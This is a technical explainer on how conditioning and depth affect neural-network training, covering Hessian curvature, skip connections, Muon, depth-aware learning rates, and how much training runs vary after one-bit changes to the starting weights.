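The loss ½(100w₁² + w₂²) has its minimum at (0, 0). Its curvature is 100 along w₁ and 1 along w₂, so the curvature matrix has κ = 100. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w₁ by 1 − 100η and w₂ by 1 − η. If η exceeds 0.02, w₁ grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate for both weights, and w₂ can shrink by at most 2% per step.

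The best fixed learning rate is 2/(100 + 1). Both weights then shrink by a factor of 99/101 per step, and in general the factor is

(κ − 1) / (κ + 1)

For large κ this is about 1 − 2/κ, so the number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to κ. Bringing the weights a thousand times closer to the minimum takes about 345 steps when κ is 100 and about 34,500 when κ is 10,000. With momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, the number of steps is proportional to √κ instead.

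A large κ does not always matter in practice. At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 50.5, and 50 of that comes from w₁. A learning rate of 0.01 removes this part in a single step. Progress is slow after that, but only 1% of the loss is left.

### The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix

For a network, the Hessian of the loss plays the role of the numbers 100 and 1. Let Q(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, at input x. For a squared-error loss, the chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

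Hessian = average of QᵀQ + average of (output error × second derivatives of the output)

The Hessian of the training loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. The second can have negative eigenvalues, but it shrinks towards zero as the errors do, so the Hessian almost equals the Gauss-Newton matrix near a good fit.

Most networks have more weights than their training data can determine, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has many zero eigenvalues and an infinite κ. Zhao, Singh and Lucchi (2024), in *Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks*, therefore divide the largest eigenvalue by the smallest nonzero one. They argue that gradient descent hardly moves in the directions with zero eigenvalues. Below, the κ of a Gauss-Newton matrix means this ratio.

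### How the layers enter the curvature

In a deep linear network, changing the weights of layer ℓ by a small matrix δW changes the output by

(W_L … W_{ℓ+1}) δW (W_{ℓ−1} … W_1) x

The layers below ℓ stretch the input before it reaches the change, and the layers above stretch the result. Let A_ℓ be the product of the layers above and B_ℓ the product of the layers below. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal size, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix are those of

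Σ_ℓ (A_ℓ A_ℓᵀ) ⊗ (B_ℓᵀ B_ℓ)

where ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Each term contains the squared singular values of every layer except ℓ.

The hundred-layer network of diag(1.1, 0.9) layers has 400 weights, but the curvature of its training loss has only four nonzero eigenvalues, one for each pairing of an output with an input. The largest is 100 × 1.1¹⁹⁸, about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and the smallest is 100 × 0.9¹⁹⁸, about 8.7 × 10⁻⁸. Their ratio is 1.8 × 10¹⁷, nearly the square of the input-output map's κ of 5.2 × 10⁸. Gradient descent would need around 10¹⁷ steps to correct an error in the flattest of these four directions.

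If every layer is orthogonal, each term in the sum is the identity, so the sum is L times the identity and its condition number κ is 1 at any depth. The curvature still grows in proportion to L, which is why the largest safe learning rate fell as 1/L in the orthogonal networks of Saxe and colleagues.

A badly conditioned layer does not always spoil the curvature. For a network WVx with one hidden layer, Zhao and colleagues prove that κ is at most

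κ(Σ) × (σmax(W)² + σmax(V)²) / (σmin(W)² + σmin(V)²)

where Σ is the matrix of average products of the input entries. Suppose the inputs are whitened, W is orthogonal, and V has singular values 1 and 0.001. V alone has a κ of 1,000, but the bound is about 2. Training can repair the direction that V suppresses by changing V itself, and the curvature for changes in V depends on W.

The bound for deeper networks is a weighted average with one term per layer. The terms with the worst condition numbers usually get very small weights because their smallest singular values are close to zero, so replacing the average with its largest term makes the bound too loose to be useful.

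### Depth, width and skip connections in experiments

Zhao and colleagues measured κ in randomly initialised linear networks on whitened MNIST images. At fixed width, κ grew roughly with the square of the depth. This trend probably holds only for moderate depths, because the condition number of a product of Gaussian matrices eventually grows exponentially with the number of matrices. Widening the layers in proportion to the depth slowed the growth of κ, and when the ratio of width to depth was large enough, κ fell as the network got deeper.

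Skip connections lowered κ on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper explains that adding the identity to a weight matrix raises every singular value by 1, which brings their ratios closer to 1. But this is true only for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. If W = −I, for example, adding the identity gives the zero matrix. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the derivation that skip connections lower κ.

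Batch normalisation also clearly lowered κ in a network with one hidden layer, using small, unwhitened greyscale images. Other results for nonlinear networks are similarly limited. In networks with one hidden layer, gradually changing the activation from linear to ReLU improved the conditioning, but extra width made it worse, whereas extra width improved it in linear networks.

Conditioning also depends on how many layers each skip connection spans. *Demystifying ResNet* (2016) reports that, when all branch weights are zero, the condition number of the Hessian grows without limit as depth increases if each connection spans one layer, but does not depend on depth if each spans two.

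Networks with a single number per layer show why. With one-layer branches, the output is the product of the factors (1 + w_ℓ), and we take the target to be 1.5. At zero weights, the loss has a curvature of (L + 1)/2 in the direction that increases all the weights equally and 0.5 in directions that increase one weight and decrease another by the same amount, so κ = L + 1. With two-layer branches, the factors are (1 + u_ℓ v_ℓ) and the Hessian is block-diagonal. Its blocks are identical, with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, so the ratio of the eigenvalues' magnitudes is 1 at any depth. With three weights per branch, the Hessian is zero, and gradient descent has almost no gradient to follow near the starting point.

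The Gauss-Newton matrix does not show this difference. For one-layer branches, the slow directions get all their curvature from the error term, which this matrix leaves out, so it has a single nonzero eigenvalue and its κ is 1.

### One layer at a time

The full curvature matrix of a realistic network is too large to store, so Huang, Qin and colleagues (2020) study each layer separately in *Layer-wise Conditioning Analysis in Exploring the Learning Dynamics of DNNs*. They use the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for a squared-error loss, and approximate each layer's part of it by two small matrices. One contains the average products of the layer's inputs, and the other those of the gradients at its outputs. The κ of the layer's curvature is the product of their κ's.

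In an 8-layer network small enough that its full matrix could be computed, the layer-wise results agreed with those from that matrix. Both showed that batch normalisation improved conditioning. Batch normalisation also raised the largest eigenvalue from about 10⁻⁵ to about 1. In a 20-layer network, it improved the κ of both the inputs and the gradients. Huang and colleagues compared the largest eigenvalue with those 50% and 80% of the way down the ranking, so that near-zero eigenvalues would not dominate. Without normalisation, some units output zero for every training image, which probably caused many of the smallest eigenvalues.

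Batch normalisation also stabilises training by shrinking the gradients as the weights grow, an effect independent of κ. Doubling all the weights of a plain 20-layer ReLU network multiplies each layer's gradient by 2¹⁹, about 520,000, even if the error at the output stays the same. With batch normalisation, the same doubling halves the gradients, so growing weights slow their own growth. However, a layer whose weights have become large may almost stop learning while the overall loss continues to fall.

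Kaiming He and colleagues found that a 1,202-layer residual network classified new CIFAR-10 images less accurately than a 110-layer one, and blamed overfitting. Huang and colleagues found an optimisation problem in the last linear layer, which turns the final activations into class scores. The outputs of hundreds of residual branches added up to very large inputs to this layer, which caused large gradients and then large weights. Training then reduced the loss by switching off many ReLU units. This left the last layer with small inputs and large weights, and for a while the network did no better than guessing.

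Adding one batch normalisation layer just before the last linear layer solved the problem. Pre-activation networks, the later design that He and colleagues trained with 1,001 layers, already contain a similar final normalisation layer. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network misclassified, averaged over five runs.

| Network | 56 layers | 110 layers | 230 layers | 1,202 layers |
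|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.52 | 6.89 | 7.35 | 9.42 |
| Original, one normalisation layer added | 6.50 | 6.10 | 5.94 | 5.68 |
| Pre-activation | 6.89 | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.07 |
| Pre-activation, final normalisation removed | 6.75 | 6.37 | 6.32 | 7.89 |

With the added layer, error fell steadily as depth increased, and a 2,402-layer network reached an error of 5.04%. The original design failed to converge at that depth. At 1,202 layers, its error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

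The paper calls the last layer ill-conditioned, but the analysis of that layer tracked the largest eigenvalue, not κ. Large positive inputs can cause a large κ. For example, if 64 independent features each have mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the matrix of their average products has one eigenvalue of 6,401 and 63 eigenvalues of 1. Subtracting the means makes them all 1. But dividing the inputs by a well-chosen constant, which leaves κ unchanged, also helped training, so the size of the inputs was at least part of the problem.

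### When depth improves the conditioning

In 2020, Naman Agarwal, Pranjal Awasthi and Satyen Kale proved that depth can improve the conditioning of the kernel matrix over the training examples. Each entry measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. If each row of Q contains the derivatives of the output for one example with respect to the weights, the kernel matrix is QQᵀ and the Gauss-Newton matrix is QᵀQ divided by the number of examples. These matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to that constant factor, so the theorem is directly about the curvature of the loss.

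The effect is easiest to see when only the last layer is trained. The kernel then consists of the inner products between the examples' final activations. For two examples with activations of length 1 and correlation ρ, the kernel is [[1, ρ], [ρ, 1]], and its condition number is κ = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 199 when ρ is 0.99.

The theorem requires activations scaled to have mean zero and variance one for normally distributed inputs. An example is φ(z) = (z + (z² − 1)/√2)/√2. In a very wide random layer, this activation changes the correlation from ρ to (ρ + ρ²)/2. Ten layers reduce a correlation of 0.99 to 0.59, which lowers κ from 199 to 3.9, and after twenty layers κ is about 1.006. A linear layer leaves ρ unchanged, which is one reason the linear networks of Zhao and colleagues do not show the same benefit at fixed width.

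But pulling similar examples apart also makes the network's output more sensitive to small errors, which here grow by a factor of about √1.5, or 1.22, per layer. A difference the size of one float32 rounding error grows to the size of the signal in roughly 80 layers. Extreme depth also harms generalisation. When the kernel matrix is almost the identity, the network treats all examples as unrelated, so training on one image does almost nothing to improve its predictions on another.

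### Saddles that flatten with depth

In residual networks, signals may pass through stably even though parts of the loss are extremely flat. Peyré describes a residual network in two dimensions whose only local minima are global, but whose saddle points become flatter as depth increases. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero, and the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

A small calculation shows how this happens. Let each of L blocks multiply a complex number by 1 + z/L, using the same complex weight z in every block. This amounts to rotating and scaling a point in the plane. Suppose the whole network should rotate the plane by half a turn, so that its target is −1. The loss is

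|(1 + z/L)^L + 1|²

At depth eight, eight values of z have zero loss, and they lie on a circle around a saddle at z = −8. Peyré shows the same arrangement for his example.

At the saddle, z = −L, every block multiplies its input by zero and the loss is 1. Within L/2 of the saddle, |1 + z/L| is at most 1/2, so the loss differs from 1 by at most about 2 × 2^(−L). This bound is 0.008 for 8 blocks and 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ for 100. The gradient is similarly small, so gradient descent would not escape in any practical length of time. The Hessian at the saddle is zero, so its condition number cannot describe the problem.

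This is consistent with the earlier guarantee for residual networks, which assumed that each branch has a gain of at most K/L for a fixed K. At the saddle, the branch cancels the skip connection completely, which requires K = L. Ordinary training starts with z near zero, and the saddle moves further away as L increases.

*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (Zhang and Peyré, 2026) proves that the training loss of a linear residual network falls exponentially, at a rate that does not vanish with depth, if the gain of every branch stays below B/L throughout training. However, the guaranteed rate contains a factor of about e^(−2B), which is 0.14 for B = 1 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for B = 10. Ordinary training also does not automatically keep the gains within this bound.

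Models with shared or smoothly varying weights also differ from most trained networks. In *What Extra Euler Steps Reveal About Residual Networks*, Grimalt (2026) interpolated between the weights of neighbouring blocks in trained image networks, and accuracy fell by 8 to 23 percentage points. In one network, nine consecutive blocks added corrections in nearly perpendicular directions. So although flat saddles have been proven possible in simple models, it is unclear how often real training runs come near one.

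### Adaptive and second-order methods

Preconditioning compensates for uneven curvature by multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. In the two-weight example, dividing the first component of the gradient by 100 gives both directions the same effective curvature, so gradient descent reaches the minimum in one step. Preconditioning improves the conditioning of the optimisation problem but does not change the network's input-output map at any given weights.

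Adaptive methods such as Adam divide the update for each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This helps most when the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. Rotating the example by 45 degrees gives the curvature matrix

[[50.5, 49.5], [49.5, 50.5]]

Its κ is still 100, but both weights now have the same curvature of 50.5. Rescaling them separately cannot improve κ.

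Second-order methods also account for the interactions between weights. Exact versions are impractical, since a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a curvature matrix with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC approximates this matrix using two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for its output gradients, which together have 34 million entries. Layer-wise conditioning analysis uses the same approximation. The Shampoo optimiser also uses two small matrices per layer. Zhao and colleagues note that the optimiser Sophia worked better with a preconditioner based on the Gauss-Newton matrix than with one based on the full Hessian.

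### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, improves the conditioning of the update to each weight matrix. If the update G has singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces it with UVᵀ, which sets every singular value to 1. Computing a full SVD at every step would be slow, so Muon uses Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications.

In its simplest form, the method divides G by the root of the sum of its squared entries, which brings all singular values to at most 1, and then repeats

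X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This leaves U and V unchanged and replaces each singular value s by 1.5s − 0.5s³, which moves it towards 1.

Take G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose singular values are 1.618 and 0.618. Dividing by √3 gives the starting matrix [[0.577, 0.577], [0, 0.577]], and the first round turns it into [[0.674, 0.577], [−0.096, 0.674]]. The singular values change as follows:

| Round | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
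|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.934 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.880 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

After five rounds, the matrix agrees to within 0.001 with the rotation [[0.894, 0.447], [−0.447, 0.894]], which is UVᵀ.

This version is slow for very small singular values, which grow by a factor of only 1.5 per round. Muon instead replaces s by 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. Five rounds raise a singular value of 0.001 to about 0.47, compared with 0.008 for the simple version. The tradeoff is that the results are only approximately 1 (0.74 and 1.06 in the example above).

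Orthogonalising the updates can also compensate for a badly conditioned loss. In the single-layer example from the first section, one input entry was a thousand times smaller than the other, which gave the loss a κ of a million. If the two weights that need correcting are off by the same amount, one has a gradient a million times smaller than the other's. Exact orthogonalisation would make their updates equal. After five rounds of Muon's iteration, one update is still about 1,400 times smaller than the other.

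Muon's orthogonalised updates do not keep the weights themselves well-conditioned, because a sum of orthogonal matrices need not be orthogonal. For example, I and −I are both orthogonal, but their sum is zero. A network trained with Muon can therefore still have an ill-conditioned input-output map.

### Penalties on layer condition numbers

Baek's Chebyshev moment regularisation conditions the weights directly by adding a penalty to the loss for each layer. The penalty is mainly the logarithm of the layer's κ, with a small constant that keeps it finite when σmin is zero. A second term uses Chebyshev polynomials to smooth the distribution of the singular values between σmin and σmax. The method caps the penalty's gradient at half the length of the task's gradient to keep the penalty from dominating the task loss.

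The main test used the 15-layer tanh network from the first section, whose problem was probably the tiny gain of its starting weights rather than their κ. With the penalty, the layers' mean κ after five passes through the data was 3.4 instead of about 3,900, and accuracy was 86% instead of 10%.

The penalty may have corrected the gain by accident. Apart from the small constant, it does not depend on the overall scale of the weights, so its gradient is perpendicular to them. A finite step perpendicular to a vector always lengthens it, so repeated steps could have raised the gain. The experiment did not separate this effect from the penalty's intended one. It was also small, and 86% accuracy is low for MNIST, where the 10,000-layer plain network reached 99%.

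### Learning rates that account for depth

A learning rate that suits a 4-layer network may be far too large or too small for a 256-layer one. Maximal update parameterisation (µP) is a set of rules for rescaling a network's settings with its size, so that researchers can tune a small model and reuse the results in a large one. The rules are meant to keep the sizes of the activations, and of their changes at each training step, the same as the network grows. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules for networks that grow in both width and depth.

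Consider a residual branch αW₂W₁ with two weight matrices and a fixed multiplier α. A training step that changes the matrices by Δ₁ and Δ₂ changes the branch by

α(W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁)

The total of the random initial branches grows only like √L, but the changes all reduce the same loss, so they tend to add up and their total grows like L. Each of the three terms should therefore have a size of about 1/L. The size of the initial branch αW₂W₁ is the product of the first two terms' sizes divided by the third's, so it must also be about 1/L. With weight matrices of ordinary size, α is then 1/L.

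A branch with one weight matrix has no Δ₂Δ₁ term, so it can also use a multiplier of α = 1/√L. In a two-matrix branch with the same multiplier, limiting the first two terms to 1/L makes the third, Δ₂Δ₁, too small. The sum of this third term over all the blocks shrinks as 1/√L, to about 6% at 256 blocks.

The right learning rate depends on the optimiser. In plain gradient descent, the multiplier 1/L also shrinks the gradients of the branch weights, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to L. Peyré uses the same factor to compare training at different depths. Adam and Muon still need the 1/L multiplier, but they normalise their updates, so their learning rate doesn't have to change with depth.

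Zheng and colleagues tested the rules on small language models with up to 256 layers, mainly using Muon for the hidden weight matrices. As depth increased, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant with 1/L scaling but shifted with 1/√L scaling. Leaving the branches unscaled also seemed to work at the depths they tested, but when they removed the LayerNorm layers, the unscaled models became unstable, while the 1/L models trained stably at all depths.

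These results seem to conflict with the image experiments of Dherin and Munn, where 1/√n scaling was more accurate than 1/n at 1,000 blocks. However, the two studies differ in architecture and in the question they addressed. A rule that keeps the best learning rate constant may not give the lowest loss when the learning rate is tuned for each model. In one of the language-model experiments, which used Sophia, the standard settings reached a lower loss after tuning.

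Depth-aware scaling controls the size of the updates and their effect on the activations. Muon evens out an update's singular values, and second-order methods correct for differences in curvature within a layer, but depth-aware scaling does neither.

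## Training twice with one bit changed

Summers and Dinneen tested how strongly a trained network depends on its starting weights. They trained the same network twice, changing the last bit of one starting weight the second time.

### The one-bit experiment

Two ordinary training runs differ because the software draws random starting weights, shuffles the training images, and crops and flips them at random. The low-level library cuDNN also gives slightly different results each time, because its fastest operations are nondeterministic. Summers and Dinneen fixed all the random choices and switched cuDNN to its deterministic mode, which slowed training by about 15%.

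They trained a 14-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, or passes through the training data. For the second run, they changed one weight in the first layer to the neighbouring float32 number. For example, this could change a weight from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

| Epochs completed | Accuracy of the two runs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
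| 1 | 25.74% and 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% and 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% and 30.85% | 10.42 |
| 500 | 90.12% and 90.0% | 0.12 |

The gap in accuracy nearly closed, but one-bit changes still produced different networks. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks, changing one bit of a randomly chosen weight each time. On average, a pair of these networks gave different answers for 10.6% of the test images. The table compares these runs with sets of 100 runs that differed in other ways.

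| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Crops and flips | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's nondeterminism | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The combined standard deviation of the first four sources was only 0.26 points. It would have been about 0.47 if they had contributed separately, because their variances would add. Each source seems to trigger the same instability, which produces nearly all of the variation. A small recurrent language model behaved the same way. Its perplexity had a standard deviation of 0.19 after one-bit changes and 0.18 when all the random sources varied.

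In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated the test with a larger change. He multiplied one random weight of a nine-layer network by 1.001, a change of roughly ten thousand float32 steps. After 128 epochs, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained from different seeds. In short training runs, the single change caused less disagreement than new seeds (7.0–7.5% against about 8.5%), so the instability takes time to reach its full effect.

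### The training run as an ill-conditioned map

Summers and Dinneen summarise their example with two condition numbers: 1.8 × 10⁷ for cross-entropy, the loss that the classifier minimises, and 2.6 × 10⁸ for accuracy. Both are absolute ratios of the change in the final score to the change in the starting weight. Cross-entropy on the test images fell from 0.3519 to 0.34335, and neighbouring float32 numbers near 0.0067 are 4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so

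0.00855 / (4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁷ for cross-entropy

0.12 / (4.66 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁸ for accuracy

The second calculation measures accuracy in percentage points, which makes accuracy look 14 times more sensitive than cross-entropy. Measuring accuracy as a fraction would give 2.6 × 10⁶, making it look 7 times less sensitive than cross-entropy.

Relative changes avoid this problem. The weight changed by 7.0 × 10⁻⁸ of its value and the cross-entropy by 2.4%, a ratio of about 350,000. For accuracy, the ratio is about 19,000. Dividing the weight's change by the length of the whole vector of starting weights, instead of by the size of that one weight, would make both ratios larger.

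These ratios show that training is extremely sensitive, but their exact values depend mostly on the size of the change the experimenter chose. They are not condition numbers in the strict sense, which apply to changes so small that the output responds in proportion. Here the response has already levelled off, since replacing every starting weight causes about as much variation as changing one bit. Jordan's change was about ten thousand times larger and had a similar effect, so the same calculation would give a ratio about ten thousand times smaller. A one-bit change in float64 would give a ratio about 500 million times larger if its effect grew to the same size.

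### What the variation means in practice

Suppose a researcher trains an old and a new design once each, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The difference between the two results then has a standard deviation of 0.37 points. An apparent improvement of 0.3 points could easily be luck, so the researcher would need to average several runs of each design to check whether it is real.

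A run with above-average accuracy has usually not produced a better network, however. Jordan trained the nine-layer network 60,000 times, for 64 epochs each. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

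The explanation is that each image has its own probability of error, and errors on different images are almost independent. Let ε_i be the fraction of runs that misclassify image i, and let n be the number of test images. If errors are independent, the variance of the test accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality between runs. Subtracting the variances gives √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, which is how much accuracy would vary between runs if tested on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan's own estimate is 0.033. For an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the estimate is 0.034.

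Changing one bit therefore mainly affects which images the network gets wrong, and hardly affects how many it would get wrong in the long run. This matters to anyone relying on a particular prediction, but someone choosing between designs can mostly ignore it.

In some cases, though, some runs really are better than others. After only 4 epochs of training, the estimated standard deviation between runs on unlimited test data was 0.52 points. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) to recognise paraphrases, it was 2.08 points for the language model BERT-Large and 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Networks trained on ImageNet also differed more when Jordan tested them on unfamiliar kinds of images. The estimate for sketches was 0.257 points.

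Summers and Dinneen reduced the variation without longer training. They saved the network at five points in a single run and averaged the saved versions' predictions over cropped and flipped copies of each test image. This cut the variation by an average of 61% across their five measures. Capping the gradients or changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the length of training did not help.

### How training amplifies rounding errors

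Training rounds at every step, so bits can change without anyone altering them deliberately. In *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of this rounding on a 56-layer residual network. Gradient descent normally multiplies the gradient g by the learning rate η, but they computed (η/k) × (kg), where k is an odd number such as 3. The two products are equal in exact arithmetic, but their last bits may differ in float32.

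With all random choices fixed, training with six values of k gave final accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, averaged over six orderings of the training data. Changing which images went into each batch gave a standard deviation of 0.17 points, although it disturbed the gradient about 200 million times as much. The effect persisted in float64, with the Adam optimiser, and with a smooth activation in place of ReLU, so the sudden change in ReLU's slope at zero is not the main cause.

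The size of the training steps matters more. When Sun and colleagues used a small enough fixed learning rate, the differences between the runs shrank over time instead of growing. This fits with Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing the learning rate did not reduce variation, since the lowest peak rate they tried was 0.1, the rate at which Sun and colleagues had first seen the amplification.

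As in the earlier example with two weights, each step multiplies a small error by 1 − ηc, where c is the curvature in its direction, so the error grows if c is negative or if ηc exceeds 2. If the curvature were the same everywhere, growth from overly large steps would continue until training diverged. In a network, the curvature varies, so the growing error can move the weights to a region where it stops growing. Sun and colleagues call this a restrained instability. They derive it for a network with one convolutional layer and a single training image, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for the 56-layer network.

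A loss with one weight shows how an error can grow quickly while the weight itself stays bounded. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the loss ¼w⁴ − ½w², which has minima at −1 and 1. With a learning rate of 2, each step replaces w by

w − 2(w³ − w) = 3w − 2w³

Writing w as √2 sin θ turns this step into θ → 3θ, because sin 3θ = 3 sin θ − 4 sin³ θ. The weight stays between −√2 and √2, but a small error in θ triples at every step. An error of 6 × 10⁻⁸, about the size of one float32 rounding error, grows to around 1 in 15 steps. After that, the two copies of the weight are unrelated.

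### Lyapunov exponents and the learning rate

The Lyapunov exponent of training is the average logarithm of this growth per step. In the one-weight example, it is ln 3, or about 1.10. Small differences grow exponentially when the exponent is positive and shrink when it is negative.

Jiménez-González and colleagues measured such exponents for a tanh network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained on MNIST. They used the whole training set for every step, so no randomness remained. From each of 50 starting points, they trained the network and five copies whose starting weights differed from the original's by at most 10⁻⁸, and tracked the total difference between the weights.

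At a learning rate of 10, the difference grew exponentially for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. The average exponent was 0.68 per epoch, so the difference roughly doubled every epoch. Thirty doublings are enough for a difference of 10⁻⁸ to grow as large as the weights. At this rate, switching from float32 to float64 would delay the divergence by only about 30 epochs.

The exponent became positive at a learning rate between 1 and 10. Training reached 90% test accuracy in the fewest epochs at a rate of about 7.5, where almost every starting point led to exponential growth. The pattern was similar with other activations, with a small convolutional network and on CIFAR-10. In the follow-up paper *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) reduced all 50,000 weights to a single number per epoch and recovered much the same exponents.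 The final states of nearly identical starts also became much more scattered above a learning rate of about 7.5.

Jordan found a related pattern in ordinary training with random batches. Accuracy peaked at a learning rate of 0.5. Doubling the rate to 1.0 lowered accuracy and made the estimated variance on unlimited data five times larger. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is the largest one that does not cause real differences in quality between runs. In both studies, the most useful learning rates are close to the point where training becomes unstable, although the studies measure instability differently.

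The value of 0.68 does not carry over to ordinary training, which uses random batches, much lower learning rates and larger networks. Exponential growth may also be brief there. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tracked the distance between two copies of a 20-layer residual network during standard training on CIFAR-10 and found that it did not grow exponentially over the run. However, the curves for small and large initial changes were nearly indistinguishable. Steady proportional growth would have kept them apart, so the distance probably grew very quickly at first and then levelled off.

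### Early and late changes

Kwok and colleagues also tested how sensitivity changes during training. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the weights of one copy once, and then trained both copies on identical batches. The changes ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the size of the starting weights. They made the smallest changes even smaller by altering only a fraction of the weights, down to a single weight.

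Their main measure was the loss barrier. They measured the training loss along the straight line between the two trained networks' weights and recorded how far it rose above a linear interpolation of the two networks' losses. A barrier near zero suggests that the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

Changing a single weight at the start was enough to create a barrier. But when they made their changes 0.5% of the way through training, the barriers were much smaller. Training took 25,000 steps, so this was after about 125 steps, a third of one pass through the data. Halfway through, only a change of 10% still produced a barrier. A longer warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value, made the network less sensitive but did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. (The main text and the appendix disagree on whether larger batches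 and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, make training more or less stable.)

Pre-trained weights are usually a much more stable starting point for fine-tuning than random weights, but longer pre-training does not always help. Longer pre-training made image networks more stable, but the most heavily pre-trained version of BERT had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks.

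The rapid loss of sensitivity seems to conflict with an earlier result. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks identically for a number of epochs, then let their random seeds differ. When the runs separated after 50 of the 500 epochs, the final variation in accuracy was nearly as large as usual. It declined only gradually as they delayed the separation further.

Kwok and colleagues made one change, kept the training noise identical afterwards, and measured a barrier between the networks. Summers and Dinneen let the noise differ until the end of training and measured the spread of the networks' accuracies.

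Much of the disagreement must come from the measure, because the difference in noise is not enough to explain it. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) also let the noise differ until the end of training, but measured the rise in error along the straight line between the two networks' weights. By this measure, every network except a small MNIST one was unstable at the start and became stable early in training.

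Networks without a barrier between them can still differ a great deal. In one of Kwok and colleagues' experiments, a 50-layer network pre-trained on one set of images was fine-tuned on another. A change of 0.001% near the start left the weights of the two copies 39.4 apart, and a change of 1% left them 40.4 apart, with zero barrier in both cases. Making the change a thousand times larger barely affected the final distance, so even in this stable setting a tiny change led to different final weights. In their other experiments, networks without a barrier also processed the same images differently internally.

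The two findings are therefore compatible. The first few hundred steps largely determine which basin a network ends up in, but later changes still affect where it settles within that basin and probably which images it misclassifies. According to Jordan's analysis, independent errors on individual images are enough to produce the usual variation in accuracy. Jordan also found that the later the single weight was changed, the fewer predictions differed at the end.

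### The role of depth

Linear models barely react to one-bit changes, but networks with even one hidden layer are sensitive to them. Summers and Dinneen measured the effect on CIFAR-10 in networks of several depths.

| Network | Standard deviation of accuracy after one-bit changes (points) | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 0.28 | 23.4% |
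| One hidden layer, convolutional | 0.14 | 6.4% |
| 6-layer residual | 0.41 | 19.8% |
| 10-layer residual | 0.25 | 13.5% |
| 14-layer residual | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| 18-layer residual | 0.13 | 4.7% |

A linear classifier has a convex loss, so there are no separate basins and no directions of negative curvature to drive nearby runs apart. Adding a hidden layer removes this guarantee, so training can be unstable even without the long products of layer Jacobians that make very deep networks ill-conditioned as functions of their input.

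Among the residual networks, the variation fell as depth increased, but this does not show that depth stabilises training. The deeper networks were also more accurate. The 6-layer network misclassified about 22% of the test images even after averaging several predictions, and the 18-layer network only about 5%. Jordan proves a link between error and variation for tasks with two classes. The proof assumes calibration, which means, for example, that about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label "cat" really are cats. If real differences in quality are negligible, the variance of test accuracy is then approximately

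error rate / 2n

With ten classes the theorem gives only a lower bound on the variance, but that bound is also proportional to the error rate. If the variance is roughly proportional to the error rate too, reducing the error from 22% to 5% should halve the standard deviation. The measured standard deviation fell by a factor of about three, so higher accuracy could explain much of the trend.

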